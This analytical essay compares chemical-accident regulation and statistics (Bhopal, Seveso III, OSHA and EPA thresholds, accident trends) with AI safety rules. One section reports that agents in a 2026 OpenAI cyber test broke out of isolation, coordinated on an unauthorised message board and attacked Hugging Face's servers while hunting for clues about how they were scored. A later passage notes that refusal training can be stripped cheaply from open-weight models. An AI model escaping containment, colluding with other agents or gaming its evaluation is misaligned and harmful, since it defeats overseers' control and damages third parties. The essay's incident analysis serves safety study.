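Mylius finds that AI developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. He suggests that developers use STPA alongside the tests they already run. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot examined the reliability of a service, so it is only modest evidence that STPA would prevent an AI catastrophe.

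### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolated test environments to contain them. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work without contact with the others.

About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

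The origins of the attack look much like those of a normal accident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 test tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of the unsolved tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents rarely gave up, and they looked for other ways to pass.

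Most of them already had the answer they needed. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had got it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI did not foresee how faulty tasks, persistent models, a shared internal service and a wrong assumption about scoring would combine.

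The attack was not the first sign of trouble, however. The dates below come from OpenAI's summary and its longer technical report.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the board's significance |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to a cyber test and a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
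| 4–5 July | An outage and signs that agents had taken over an internal service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity | Linked it to Hugging Face and began containment |

Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before that last alert.

### Unforeseen interaction or failed containment?

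In May, OpenAI could fairly have called the agents' communication a surprise. It thinks the behavior grew out of training that allowed agents to work together. By 27 June, responders had seen agents on a message board during a test of this kind, but the test continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as OpenAI missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

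The staff also had time to act, whereas operators in a tightly coupled system run out of it. The agents set up their new board on 8 July, three days before the main attack and 11 days before the alert that exposed it. OpenAI could have stopped them at any point if someone had been watching closely enough.

Common-cause failure explains more, because OpenAI had removed several barriers at once by running the models without the cyber safeguards, system prompts (standing instructions) and automatic review that it uses in its products. The agents then defeated two of the remaining barriers, their isolation from each other and from the internet, through the same internal service. Counting these two as separate layers of protection would have been the same mistake as multiplying the four 10% figures. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that security controls must be independent of one another.

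The July attack was therefore mainly an ordinary failure of containment, though it began with an interaction that few people would have predicted. It was avoidable by the standard Perrow applied to Bhopal. Leveson's approach describes it best, because someone considered stopping the test, the control action that would have prevented the attack, and decided against it. An STPA exercise could have settled beforehand what evidence would require staff to stop.

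This verdict warrants caution. Perrow warns that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident, without checking how often the same conditions did no harm. To judge the June decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts were not followed by an accident.

The independent evidence is also much stronger on what the agents did than on what OpenAI's staff did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at 7–13 July. The investigators give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope. They spent six days at the company and used AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read much of the material. The public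 depends largely on OpenAI's account for what staff knew and decided before the attack. Perrow lists investigations by interested parties among the reasons preventable accidents keep happening.

METR has since called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents, to examine whether training had reinforced the behaviour and whether it had emerged unexpectedly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

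OpenAI's remedies include stricter isolation and more automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning. Perrow's fifth premise gives a reason to worry about the monitoring, because it adds another complicated system that can fail or mislead. Leveson's approach favours simpler changes as well, such as removing impossible tasks from the test and letting an agent report that it cannot finish. These changes would take away much of the agents' reason to look for a way out.

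## Accidents at small firms and rules triggered by quantity

Many dangerous chemical sites belong to firms little known outside their own towns, whereas regulators know OpenAI well. Inspectors cannot visit every workshop and warehouse, so lawmakers in Europe and the United States chose which sites to regulate mainly by threshold quantity, the amount of a hazardous substance above which a site falls under a major-accident rule.

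### What the rules demand

In July 1976, a plant near Seveso, a town north of Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic contaminant. The European Community passed its first Seveso directive in 1982, two years before Bhopal, amended it after that accident, and replaced it in 1996 and again in 2012. Under the current version, Seveso III, every covered operator must tell the authorities what dangerous substances it holds and write a policy for preventing major accidents. The authorities must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, according to Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*.

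The US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. The National Research Council traces it to Bhopal and the 1985 leak at Institute, West Virginia. Under the act, local committees write emergency plans and review them every year. Firms must tell these committees about their stocks of dangerous chemicals and report releases immediately, but the act does not limit what they may store.

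OSHA issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992, as Congress had ordered. The standard has 14 elements, including operator training, maintenance of critical equipment, investigation of near misses and a written procedure for managing changes. Such a procedure is supposed to catch changes like UCIL's switch from pumps to nitrogen pressure. According to an OSHA booklet, the standard covers any process that contains a listed chemical at or above its threshold quantity, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquids or gases.

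EPA's Risk Management Program followed in 1996. It adds duties to the public, such as estimating the worst-case release and sending EPA a summary of the site's safety plan. The most demanding of its three levels, Program 3, is nearly identical to OSHA's standard. Program 2, which EPA designed largely for simpler processes at smaller businesses, omits several elements, including management of change and safety reviews before start-up. This reduces paperwork for small firms, but they can improvise as easily as UCIL did.

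### Bhopal's 41 tonnes under today's rules

All four rules would cover tank E610 today, but their thresholds for MIC differ widely. OSHA's *List of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, Toxics and Reactives (Mandatory)* sets the threshold at 250 pounds. A list published by Forsyth County, North Carolina, gives EPA's risk management threshold as 10,000 pounds, 40 times as much.

| Rule | Threshold for MIC | Bhopal's 41 tonnes as a multiple |
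|---|---|---|
| Right-to-know act | 500 lb (227 kg) | About 180 |
| OSHA standard | 250 lb (113 kg) | About 360 |
| EPA programme | 10,000 lb (4.5 tonnes) | About 9 |
| Seveso III | 150 kg, with upper-tier duties from the start | About 270 |

The American thresholds differ partly because the rules protect different people. A leak can kill a worker beside the tank even if it is far too small to kill people outside the fence. Even so, 4.5 tonnes is a high threshold for MIC in a rule meant to protect the public. A plant with four tonnes would not have to send EPA a worst-case analysis, although that amount is nearly 27 times Europe's upper-tier threshold. OSHA's standard and the right-to-know act would still apply to the plant.

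### Adding up small stocks

A site can hold several dangerous substances, each just under its own threshold. Seveso III deals with this by dividing each quantity, *q*, by the threshold for that substance, *Q*, and adding the results:

*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + *q*₃/*Q*₃ + …

If the total is 1 or more, the directive applies. Operators calculate the total once with the lower-tier thresholds and once with the upper-tier ones. They also calculate separate totals for health, physical and environmental hazards, so a toxic gas and an explosive do not count towards the same one.

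The Polish labour-protection institute CIOP lists the directive's thresholds as 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine and 20 and 100 tonnes for bromine. Both are toxic to breathe. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 7 tonnes of bromine has a lower-tier total of

6/10 + 7/20 = 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95

and falls outside the directive. One more tonne of bromine raises the total to exactly 1.00, and the site is in the lower tier. Its upper-tier total would still be only 6/25 + 8/100 = 0.32.

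OSHA's standard would have covered the site all along. Its threshold is 1,500 pounds for each chemical, and the original stocks were about nine times that amount for chlorine and ten times for bromine. Neither the European nor the American system is stricter across the board. Europe's rule is stricter than EPA's for MIC but looser than OSHA's for chlorine and bromine.

Europe's thresholds for ammonium nitrate are even higher. They start at 350 tonnes, except for off-specification material, so the stock at West, Texas, would probably have fallen outside Seveso III as well.

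### The American rules in October 2026

EPA has changed direction on its Risk Management Program with nearly every change of president. It added requirements in 2017, withdrew most of those on accident prevention in 2019, and added more in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to withdraw or weaken many of the 2024 additions, including third-party audits and the requirement to analyse safer technologies. An August 2026 note from the law firm Spencer Fane, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, reported that public comment had closed and that a final rule was expected later in the year.

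EPA estimates that the proposal would save about $235 to $240 million a year. About $169 million of that comes from not having to adopt safer technologies. The 2,257 small private firms affected would save an average of $87,400 each over ten years, or $8,740 a year. That is less than a tenth of an engineer's typical salary, so the average small firm would gain little from the change.

The Clean Air Act also has a General Duty Clause, which requires firms to handle extremely hazardous substances safely in any quantity. It is the main federal protection against releases from sites below EPA's thresholds, and the February proposal would not change it. But National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review* (2026) reports that a separate EPA rule, effective from 26 October, excludes the clause from the requirements that a site's operating permit must cover. Firms still have the duty, but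 the public loses one way to press EPA to act on it.

### Four accidents

T2 Laboratories, in Jacksonville, Florida, had 12 employees and made a manganese compound that refiners add to petrol. On 19 December 2007, during the firm's 175th batch, the reactor's cooling failed and the reaction ran out of control. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, most of them at neighbouring businesses. The Chemical Safety Board found that the owners had not recognised the danger of a runaway reaction. The reactor had no backup cooling, and its pressure-relief device was inadequate for a runaway reaction.

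OSHA's list includes neither the sodium metal that T2 used nor the additive it made. EPA's *List of Lists* (2024) gives the additive an emergency-planning threshold of only 100 pounds but no threshold under the Risk Management Program. American law therefore treated the additive as dangerous enough for local planners to know about, but that would not have required T2 to study the reaction. The danger came from how the ingredients reacted with each other, which a list of single substances can easily miss.

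On 19 February 1999, an explosion at Concept Sciences, a start-up near Allentown, Pennsylvania, killed four employees and a manager at a neighbouring business. The company was distilling its first commercial batch of hydroxylamine at a new site. Hydroxylamine is used in making semiconductors and can explode when it is hot and concentrated. The vessel that exploded held several hundred pounds of it, well under the 2,500-pound threshold in OSHA's process safety standard, but the threshold applies to the whole process, not to one vessel. OSHA cited the company for violating the standard, which means the agency thought it applied. The Chemical Safety Board found that the company knew about the explosion hazard but had not designed the process to deal with it.

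Accurate Energetic Systems made military and commercial explosives in rural Tennessee. An explosion on 10 October 2025 destroyed one of its buildings and killed 16 people. OSHA's process safety standard covers the manufacture of explosives in any quantity. EPA's risk management programme did not apply to the plant because it no longer covers high explosives.

Sigachi Industries made microcrystalline cellulose, a nontoxic powder used to bind tablets, at Pashamylaram in the Indian state of Telangana. About 140 people were at work there on 30 June 2025 when an explosion, probably of dust, wrecked the plant. Fifty-four people died, including eight whose bodies were never found. Sigachi was a publicly traded company with several plants, so it was small only compared with a firm such as UCC. OSHA's list would not have covered its product either, because the list includes cellulose nitrate, an explosive,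 but not ordinary cellulose.

OSHA's standard applied both in Tennessee and at Concept Sciences, so thresholds were not the main problem there. T2 and Sigachi are better evidence of a gap, because their hazards were not on the list at all. Lowering the threshold for MIC or chlorine would not have helped in either case. In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board reviewed 167 serious American accidents involving reactive chemicals and found that more than half involved substances outside OSHA's standard. It recommended that OSHA cover reactive hazards more broadly, but OSHA has not done so.

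### Are small firms more dangerous?

Four accidents cannot show whether small firms are more dangerous, because investigators do not report on the thousands of small firms that had no accident. Studies of many sites reach different conclusions depending on the denominator they use to calculate accident rates.

Large plants have more accidents per site than small ones. Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe (2003) studied accident histories that American firms had filed with EPA, and found more accidents at sites with more employees and larger or more hazardous stocks. In the Seveso figures, upper-tier sites had major accidents about three times as often as lower-tier ones. This is unsurprising, because a large plant has more tanks, pipes and valves that can fail.

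*Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk*, a 2006 RAND study by Mendeloff and colleagues, found more deaths per worker at smaller workplaces. Most of those deaths did not involve chemical releases, so the study is only indirect evidence about chemical accidents. But deaths are a better guide to risk than injuries, which are easier to hide and which small employers are more likely to leave unreported.

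Suppose a large plant has 100 times the stock of a small one and three times as many accidents. The small plant then has 33 times as many accidents per tonne stored. A mayor deciding which of the two plants to worry about should compare accidents per site, but a government thinking of splitting one large stock among 100 small firms should compare accidents per tonne. At those rates, the split would raise the total number of accidents 33-fold, though each would be much smaller.

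Small firms also get less scrutiny. EPA's accident histories come only from sites above its quantity thresholds, so the smallest firms are missing from the data. Small firms are probably less dangerous per site than large ones, but more dangerous relative to the amount of chemicals they handle. Both risks are probably somewhat higher than official records show.

### The case for thresholds

Thresholds have a good practical defence, which is that inspectors have limited time. The EU directive normally requires a visit every year to each of about 4,750 upper-tier sites and every three years to each of about 6,300 lower-tier sites, or about 6,850 visits a year in total. Visiting every site yearly would take over 11,000. Inspectors already fall short of the lower figure, and in 2019–2022 they reached only 65% of upper-tier sites each year. Adding many thousands of small workshops would leave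 them less time for the sites where a single accident could kill hundreds.

A threshold also gives firms a reason to hold less of a chemical. A plant with 11,000 pounds of MIC could escape all the duties of EPA's programme by cutting its stock to 9,900 pounds, which would reduce the hazard by only a tenth. Seveso's two tiers soften this problem for most substances, because a firm that drops below the upper threshold still has lower-tier duties.

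Regulators can sensibly use the quantity of a chemical on site to allocate inspectors, but it is a poor guide to which firms need to understand a hazard. T2 needed a competent review of its reaction far more than a yearly inspection. Regulators could require firms to carry out such a review at any quantity and reserve inspections for the largest sites.

### Thresholds for AI

AI laws use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, to trigger their rules, much as chemical laws use tonnes. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one basic step of arithmetic. Some AI laws add a second trigger, the developer's revenue.

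| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; fuller duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
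| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's after amendment | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it is capable enough, and a developer whose model is above that threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. This flexibility would have been useful to OSHA, which had no quick way to cover T2's reaction. California's act counts the compute spent on both original training and later fine-tuning. This resembles the Seveso sum, but the total covers only one model and leaves out what several models might do together.

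A revenue threshold measures whether a developer can afford to comply, and that is only loosely related to what its model can do. The Bhopal plant's weak sales likewise did not indicate how hazardous its tank was. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so its threshold would cover a subsidiary like UCIL through its parent. But an independent developer with a dangerous model and few customers would not face the fuller duties.

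Compute thresholds have a problem that chemical thresholds lack. A tonne of MIC is as toxic as it was in 1984, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. If that rate holds, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years:

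8 months × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

Ho and colleagues' range was about 5 to 14 months, so the delay could be as short as 17 months or as long as nearly four years. Either way, a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the capability lawmakers had in mind. If they wrote it to cover only the most capable models at the time, it will also start covering ordinary ones as training runs grow.

### A four-month lag

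In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A person can download and run an open-weight model without the compute or revenue that triggers these laws. The model's developer may have to test it and report on it, but someone who runs a copy at home generally does not. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a person who modifies a model usually takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses at least a third as much compute as the original training.

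Thresholds are still useful despite this. The first developer to reach a dangerous capability will almost certainly be above the threshold, because getting there takes an enormous training run. If the law requires that developer to report what it finds, governments and software companies get some warning before an open-weight model can do the same. Four months is enough to fix a known fault in widely used software, though many users are slow to install the fix. It is far too short to build a vaccine factory or replace the control systems of a power grid.

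The figure is also an average across many skills, so an open-weight model could match a closed one sooner in hacking and later in biology. Regulators would learn more by measuring the lag separately for each dangerous capability. If a developer uses a model internally for months before releasing it, the real gap is also longer than the one measured between released models.

### What small developers can and cannot do

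A small developer cannot yet train a frontier model from nothing. Suppose one Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost nearly $140 million, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments, and would take a firm with 1,000 chips almost eight years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million and take the same firm under ten months, which a well-funded start-up could manage.

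Changing an existing model is much cheaper than training a new one. A small developer can download an open-weight model, train it further on its own data and connect it to software tools. It can also undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which researchers have repeatedly done with little compute. As at T2, the hazard may come from combining components and be missing from the documentation for each one.

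Money limits how many copies of a model a developer can run. Suppose a server with eight chips costs $16 an hour and can run 50 agents at once. Running 30,000 agents, as Anthropic does, would take 600 servers and cost about $230,000 a day, which is too much for most small firms. Running 700, the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, would take 14 servers and cost about $5,400 a day. Those agents used models that OpenAI had not released as open weights, so a small firm could not have copied the attack in July 2026. If open-weight models catch up in hacking as quickly as they do on average, a small firm would soon have capable enough models and could afford the servers to run them.

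## Whether major chemical accidents have become rarer

Official figures from the United States and the European Union show a decline in chemical accidents over roughly the past decade, but accidents reported to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) have risen since 2021. These records count different accidents, and they provide little evidence about the chance of another Bhopal.

### Two American counts

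Every site in EPA's Risk Management Program must list its significant releases of regulated substances over the previous five years, as EPA's *Five-year accident history in initial RMP submission* explains. A release counts if it kills or injures someone, does significant damage, or forces neighbours to evacuate or shelter indoors. EPA counted 147 such accidents at 12,396 sites in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 sites in 2023. The total fell by 45%, and the rate fell by 41%, from 11.9 to 7.0 accidents per 1,000 sites. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 15 accidents between two such years, so it is unlikely to explain a drop of 66.

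The count leaves out some of the worst American accidents, including the explosions in West, Texas, in 2013 and in Tennessee in 2025, which killed 31 people in total. It omits them because EPA's list doesn't include ammonium nitrate or high explosives.

The CSB's count is broader. Since 2020 companies have had to tell the Board about any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, even at a site too small for EPA's programme. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an American nonprofit, found 83 such accidents in 2021 and 131 in 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*. Accidents with injuries or deaths rose from 60 to 89.

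Both trends could be real, since the two series overlap only in 2021–2023. Some of the CSB increase may come from companies learning about a new duty to report, and 2021 was a pandemic year. Yearly figures for fatal accidents alone would be a better test, because a company is less likely to fail to report a death. An EPA spokesperson told Inside Climate News that releases had "unequivocally declined", but EPA's analysis stops in 2023.

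Campaign groups report higher numbers. Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment, Air Alliance Houston* (2026) used EPA's own database and found an average of one incident every other day over the past decade, or about 180 a year. That is more than EPA counted even in 2014, perhaps because the groups included incidents that EPA considers too minor to count. The New Lede's *EPA moves to limit frequent chemical accidents* describes a count by the campaign network Coming Clean that found hundreds of accidents a year, most linked to fossil fuels. These broad counts show how often neighbours face a scare, but most of the incidents are far from disasters.

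### The European record

The EU's accident database, eMARS, defines major accidents more strictly. An accident must meet at least one of several criteria, such as a large enough chemical release or at least €2 million of damage on the site. Governments can also report near misses that hold useful lessons.

| Period | Accidents a year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1993 | 18 | All reported accidents |
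| 2000–2014 | 28 | Major accidents |
| 2014–2018 | 33 | Major accidents |
| 2019–2022 | 16 | Major accidents published so far |

The first figure comes from CORDIS's *The first ten years of MARS*, the second from EU Monitor, the third from slides by Maureen Wood of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the latest from the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

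The increase after 1993 does not show that European plants became more dangerous, because the number of countries and sites covered also grew. The European Community had ten members in 1984, and the EU had 28 by 2014. The European Commission reported 11,297 covered sites for 2012–2014, a net increase of 983.

Part of the recent fall also comes from changes in coverage and delays in reporting. The United Kingdom, which had about 8% of the sites, left the EU. Reports take six months to two years to appear, and the database omits accidents still under investigation. It lists 24 major accidents for 2021 but only six for 2022. Without 2022, the average is 19 a year, still well below 33.

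The European Commission states in its conclusions that there were 22 major accidents a year in 2019–2022. That average requires counting all 87 events in the database, including 24 near misses and one "other" event. The number of deaths is also unclear, because the Commission's text gives 40 and its chart adds up to 24. According to the text, 39 of the 40 died on site. At Bhopal everyone who died was outside the plant, so even a good record of European accidents mostly concerns a different kind of harm.

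Comparisons with later years may be difficult because the European Environment Agency took over accident reporting in January 2026, and governments will use a new, simpler format for their next reports on the directive, due in 2027.

### Insurers' largest losses

The insurance broker Marsh ranks the costliest accidents in oil, gas and petrochemicals in *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974–2025*. The ranking adjusts for inflation but counts only property damage and clean-up, not deaths, injuries, legal claims or lost business. An accident like Bhopal would rank low, because the gas at Bhopal killed thousands of people but did little damage to the plant.

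Successive editions of Marsh's list of the 100 largest energy-sector losses have suggested opposite trends. Insurance Journal (2010) reported Marsh's finding that companies were having fewer and less severe major losses. Intelligent Insurer's *Largest losses for energy sector occurred in past two years* (2020) reported that eight of the 100 largest had happened in 2018–19. ProgramBusiness' *COVID-19 and effective business planning drive down major energy sector losses* reported that the next edition added only two. The one after that added 14, some of them from earlier years, and the latest adds one, a California refinery fire in February 2025.

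Chance could produce swings of this size. The list has a hundred losses over 52 years, or about four in each of 26 two-year periods. At a constant rate, roughly one period in 20 would have eight or more losses, and one in ten would have one or none.

Marsh warns that the single new entry does not mean the industry had few accidents. Between 3 and 11 October 2025, the United States had accidents at two refineries, a fire at a chemical plant and an ammonia leak at a fertiliser works, none of which made the list.

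### Accidents per what?

The fall in EPA's count looks slightly smaller per site than in total because the number of sites also fell. Accident rates vary widely between sites. According to EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* for its 2024 rule, refineries and chemical manufacturers made up only 14% of the sites but had 43% of the accidents in 2016–2020 and about 80% of the costs. If many low-risk sites, such as waterworks, left the programme, the accident rate per site would rise even though no plant had become more dangerous.

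Accidents also cluster at certain plants. The American Chemistry Council (ACC), an industry group, found 530 accidents at 258 chemical plants in EPA's data for 2004–2013. The 99 plants that had more than one accident accounted for 70 per cent of the total, and one plant had 18. ACC's percentages imply about 1,450 chemical plants in the programme. If accidents had been spread randomly among these, about nine plants would have had three or more, but 54 did. Some of these plants are larger than the rest, but improving or closing a few dozen could still noticeably change the national total.

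Dividing the number of accidents by output changes the trend. World plastics production rose by 16% between 2018 and 2024, so a constant number of accidents would have meant 14% fewer per tonne. Dividing by workers can mislead, because a plant that automates half its jobs and has the same number of accidents doubles its rate per worker. Accidents per tonne measure how safely the industry makes its products, but the total number of accidents can still rise if output grows faster than the rate falls.

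### Where production has grown

The best databases miss much of the chemical industry because nearly half of world chemical sales are now in China. No international body collects compulsory accident reports from every country. A disaster like Tianjin makes news worldwide, but a fire that kills two people at a small workshop may never appear in an international record.

Marsh, an insurance broker, reports that refining and petrochemical capacity is growing rapidly in Asia Pacific, often where skilled workers are scarce and regulators vary in how closely they oversee plants. The European and American trends may therefore not hold worldwide, although Marsh is giving a judgement rather than an accident rate.

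The world's accident rate could even rise without any country's rate rising, if production shifts to countries with higher rates. Suppose rich countries make 70% of the world's chemicals, and plants elsewhere have three times as many accidents per tonne. Rich countries then cut their accident rate by 40%, but their share of production falls to 40%. If the rate elsewhere stays the same, the world's accident rate rises by 28%. If total output also doubles, the number of accidents rises by about 155%.

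Moving a plant abroad also improves the accident statistics of the country it leaves. An American accident database, for example, would not have included UCC's disaster at Bhopal.

### Did regulation cause the fall?

The European Commission's figures are weak evidence for its claim that the Seveso III Directive "significantly contributes" to a low accident rate, because the Commission does not compare them with figures from similar sites or years without such rules. The original Seveso directive created the accident database, so no matching record exists from before it. EPA has nearly the same problem, since the first accident histories that firms filed went back only five years.

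Comparing places with different rules is more promising. New Jersey requires some chemical plants to review safer technologies. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates in places with such rules were no lower than the national rate, and dropped a similar national requirement. In 2022 the agency decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries to support a conclusion, with between zero and two a year.

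EPA's second conclusion was correct. Its impact analysis lists 23 New Jersey refineries and chemical plants that already do such reviews. At the national rate implied by ACC's figures, these sites would have about eight accidents in ten years, or about four if the state's rules halved the risk. With numbers this small, a standard statistical test would detect that halving only about 40% of the time, so EPA's 2019 result could not show that the rules were useless.

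Comparing regulated sites with unregulated ones would be better still, but EPA has no accident histories for the unregulated ones. The CSB's reports cover both, so researchers could use them to make the comparison if they knew how many unregulated sites there were. That record was at risk in 2025 and 2026. According to Inside Climate News, President Trump tried to eliminate the Board by withholding its funding, but Congress continued to fund it. The Board was still working in May 2026, when it sent EPA comments on the agency's proposed rule (CSB 2026). If the Board closed, its count would end after only a few years, and nobody could tell whether the rise since 2021 had continued. A smaller budget could also distort the count, since companies may report fewer accidents if nobody checks.

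The American fall has several other possible explanations. EPA's programme had 886 fewer sites in 2023 than in 2014. Their departure would explain about 11 of the 66 fewer accidents if they were average sites, and about half if they were all refineries and chemical plants. These are net figures, so the change in which plants are open could be larger. Some firms may have moved production abroad. Others may have cut their chemical stocks to escape the rules, in which case regulation did reduce the hazard.

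EPA (2024) cited continuing serious accidents as a reason for stricter rules, while its 2026 proposal cites the fall in accidents as a reason to relax them. Former EPA staff reply in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) that the figures showing this fall predate the main parts of the 2024 rule, and that 335 accidents in 2014–2023 had effects beyond the site.

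Firms do not have to follow most of the new requirements until May 2027, so accidents fell without them. The new requirements might still prevent further accidents. The older rules probably prevented some accidents, but the available figures cannot show how many.

### Forty-two years without another Bhopal

No accident at a chemical plant has killed as many people as Bhopal in the nearly 42 years since. If such accidents happen independently at a constant rate of *λ* a year, the chance of none in 42 years is

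*e*^(−42*λ*)

This equals 5% when

*λ* = ln(20)/42 ≈ 0.071

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 7% a year, or one such accident every 14 years. At any higher rate, a period this long without one would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The true rate may be far lower, but we can't conclude that from this period alone.

The lack of another accident on Bhopal's scale is not enough to show that the risk has fallen. Bhopal was the only chemical plant accident of its size in the 42 years up to and including 1984, and there have been none in the 42 years since. If the risk was the same throughout, that single accident was equally likely to fall in either period. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in 42 years would take about 126 years without another such accident.

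Choosing Bhopal as the benchmark also introduces some selection bias. People use it because it is the worst chemical accident on record. If a later accident had killed more people, that accident would be the benchmark, and it too would have no equal since.

The same record looks more reassuring when expressed per site. If the roughly 23,000 sites in the EU and American schemes had all operated for the full 42 years, they would have 966,000 site-years between them, and the upper bound would be about three disasters per million site-years. Across 23,000 sites, that upper bound is still equivalent to a 7% chance of a disaster each year.

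### Heavy-tailed losses

Ordinary accidents are common enough to study, so one might try to estimate the risk of a disaster from them. This works badly when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. A simple model for such losses is a power law:

*P*(*X* ≥ *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*α*

Here *X* is the number of deaths in an accident, *m* is the smallest death toll counted, and *α* sets how quickly accidents become rarer as the death toll rises. Suppose the world has five accidents a year that kill at least ten people. The table shows how often one would kill at least 2,000.

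| *α* | Average time between accidents killing 2,000 or more |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 years |
| 1.0 | 40 years |
| 1.5 | 570 years |

The estimated time between disasters depends heavily on *α*, which cannot be estimated precisely from a short record. The standard error of *α* is about *α*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of accidents. Ten years at this rate gives 50 accidents. If the estimate of *α* is 1, the 95% range is about 0.72 to 1.28, so the time between disasters could be from 9 to 180 years.

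The risk of disaster can rise even as ordinary accidents become less common. In an invented example, the number of accidents falls by 45%, as in EPA's data, but companies replace small plants with large ones and *α* drops from 1.0 to 0.85. Disasters then become about a fifth more frequent, with one every 33 years instead of every 40. A regulator who tracked only the number of accidents each year would think safety had improved.

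The average from quiet years is a poor guide for the same reason. By the Commission's higher figure, accidents in the EU killed about ten people a year in 2019–2022. At that rate, it would take more than two centuries to reach even the lowest official death toll for Bhopal.

The model overstates the risk of very high death tolls, because the amount of chemicals at a site and the number of people within reach limit how many an accident can kill. Regulators can check both without waiting decades for accident data.

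### Incident records for AI

A fall in ordinary AI incidents, such as wrong answers or minor security breaches, would likewise be weak evidence that a catastrophe had become less likely. The AI record is also much shorter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and no AI accident since then has killed as many people as Bhopal did. The same calculation for four years gives an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes a year, which rules out very little. The bound may also be too low for today's models, which are far more capable than those of 2022.

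An AI incident rate has no agreed denominator either. Analysts could divide by the number of developers, models, users or running agents. If the number of agents grew tenfold, incidents could double even as the rate per agent fell by 80%.

New reporting laws in California and New York will probably raise the number of reported AI incidents at first, while companies learn what they must report, as may have happened with the CSB's rule. The number also depends on how hard developers look for incidents. Anthropic disclosed its models' test breaches about three months after the earliest of them.

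AI developers could make their records more useful by publishing near misses under a fixed definition, along with the number of agents running at the time. Near misses can reveal that a safeguard has failed before anyone is hurt, even if there are too few to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

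## How far the harm spreads

The amount of a chemical stored at a site limits how far a toxic release can cause harm. Whatever escapes also becomes more dilute as it travels, and some of it settles on the ground or reacts with moisture. The harm from an AI failure may have a much higher limit, or none that anyone can calculate in advance.

### A simple plume estimate

Engineers often estimate the concentration of a gas downwind with the Gaussian plume formula, which treats the gas as spreading sideways and upwards in a bell curve. For a steady release at ground level, the concentration along the centreline is

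*C* = *Q* / (π *u* *σ*ᵧ *σ*_z)

*Q* is the mass released each second, *u* is the wind speed, and *σ*ᵧ and *σ*_z measure how far the gas has spread sideways and upwards. Thirty tonnes over two hours gives

*Q* = 30,000 kg ÷ 7,200 s ≈ 4.2 kg/s.

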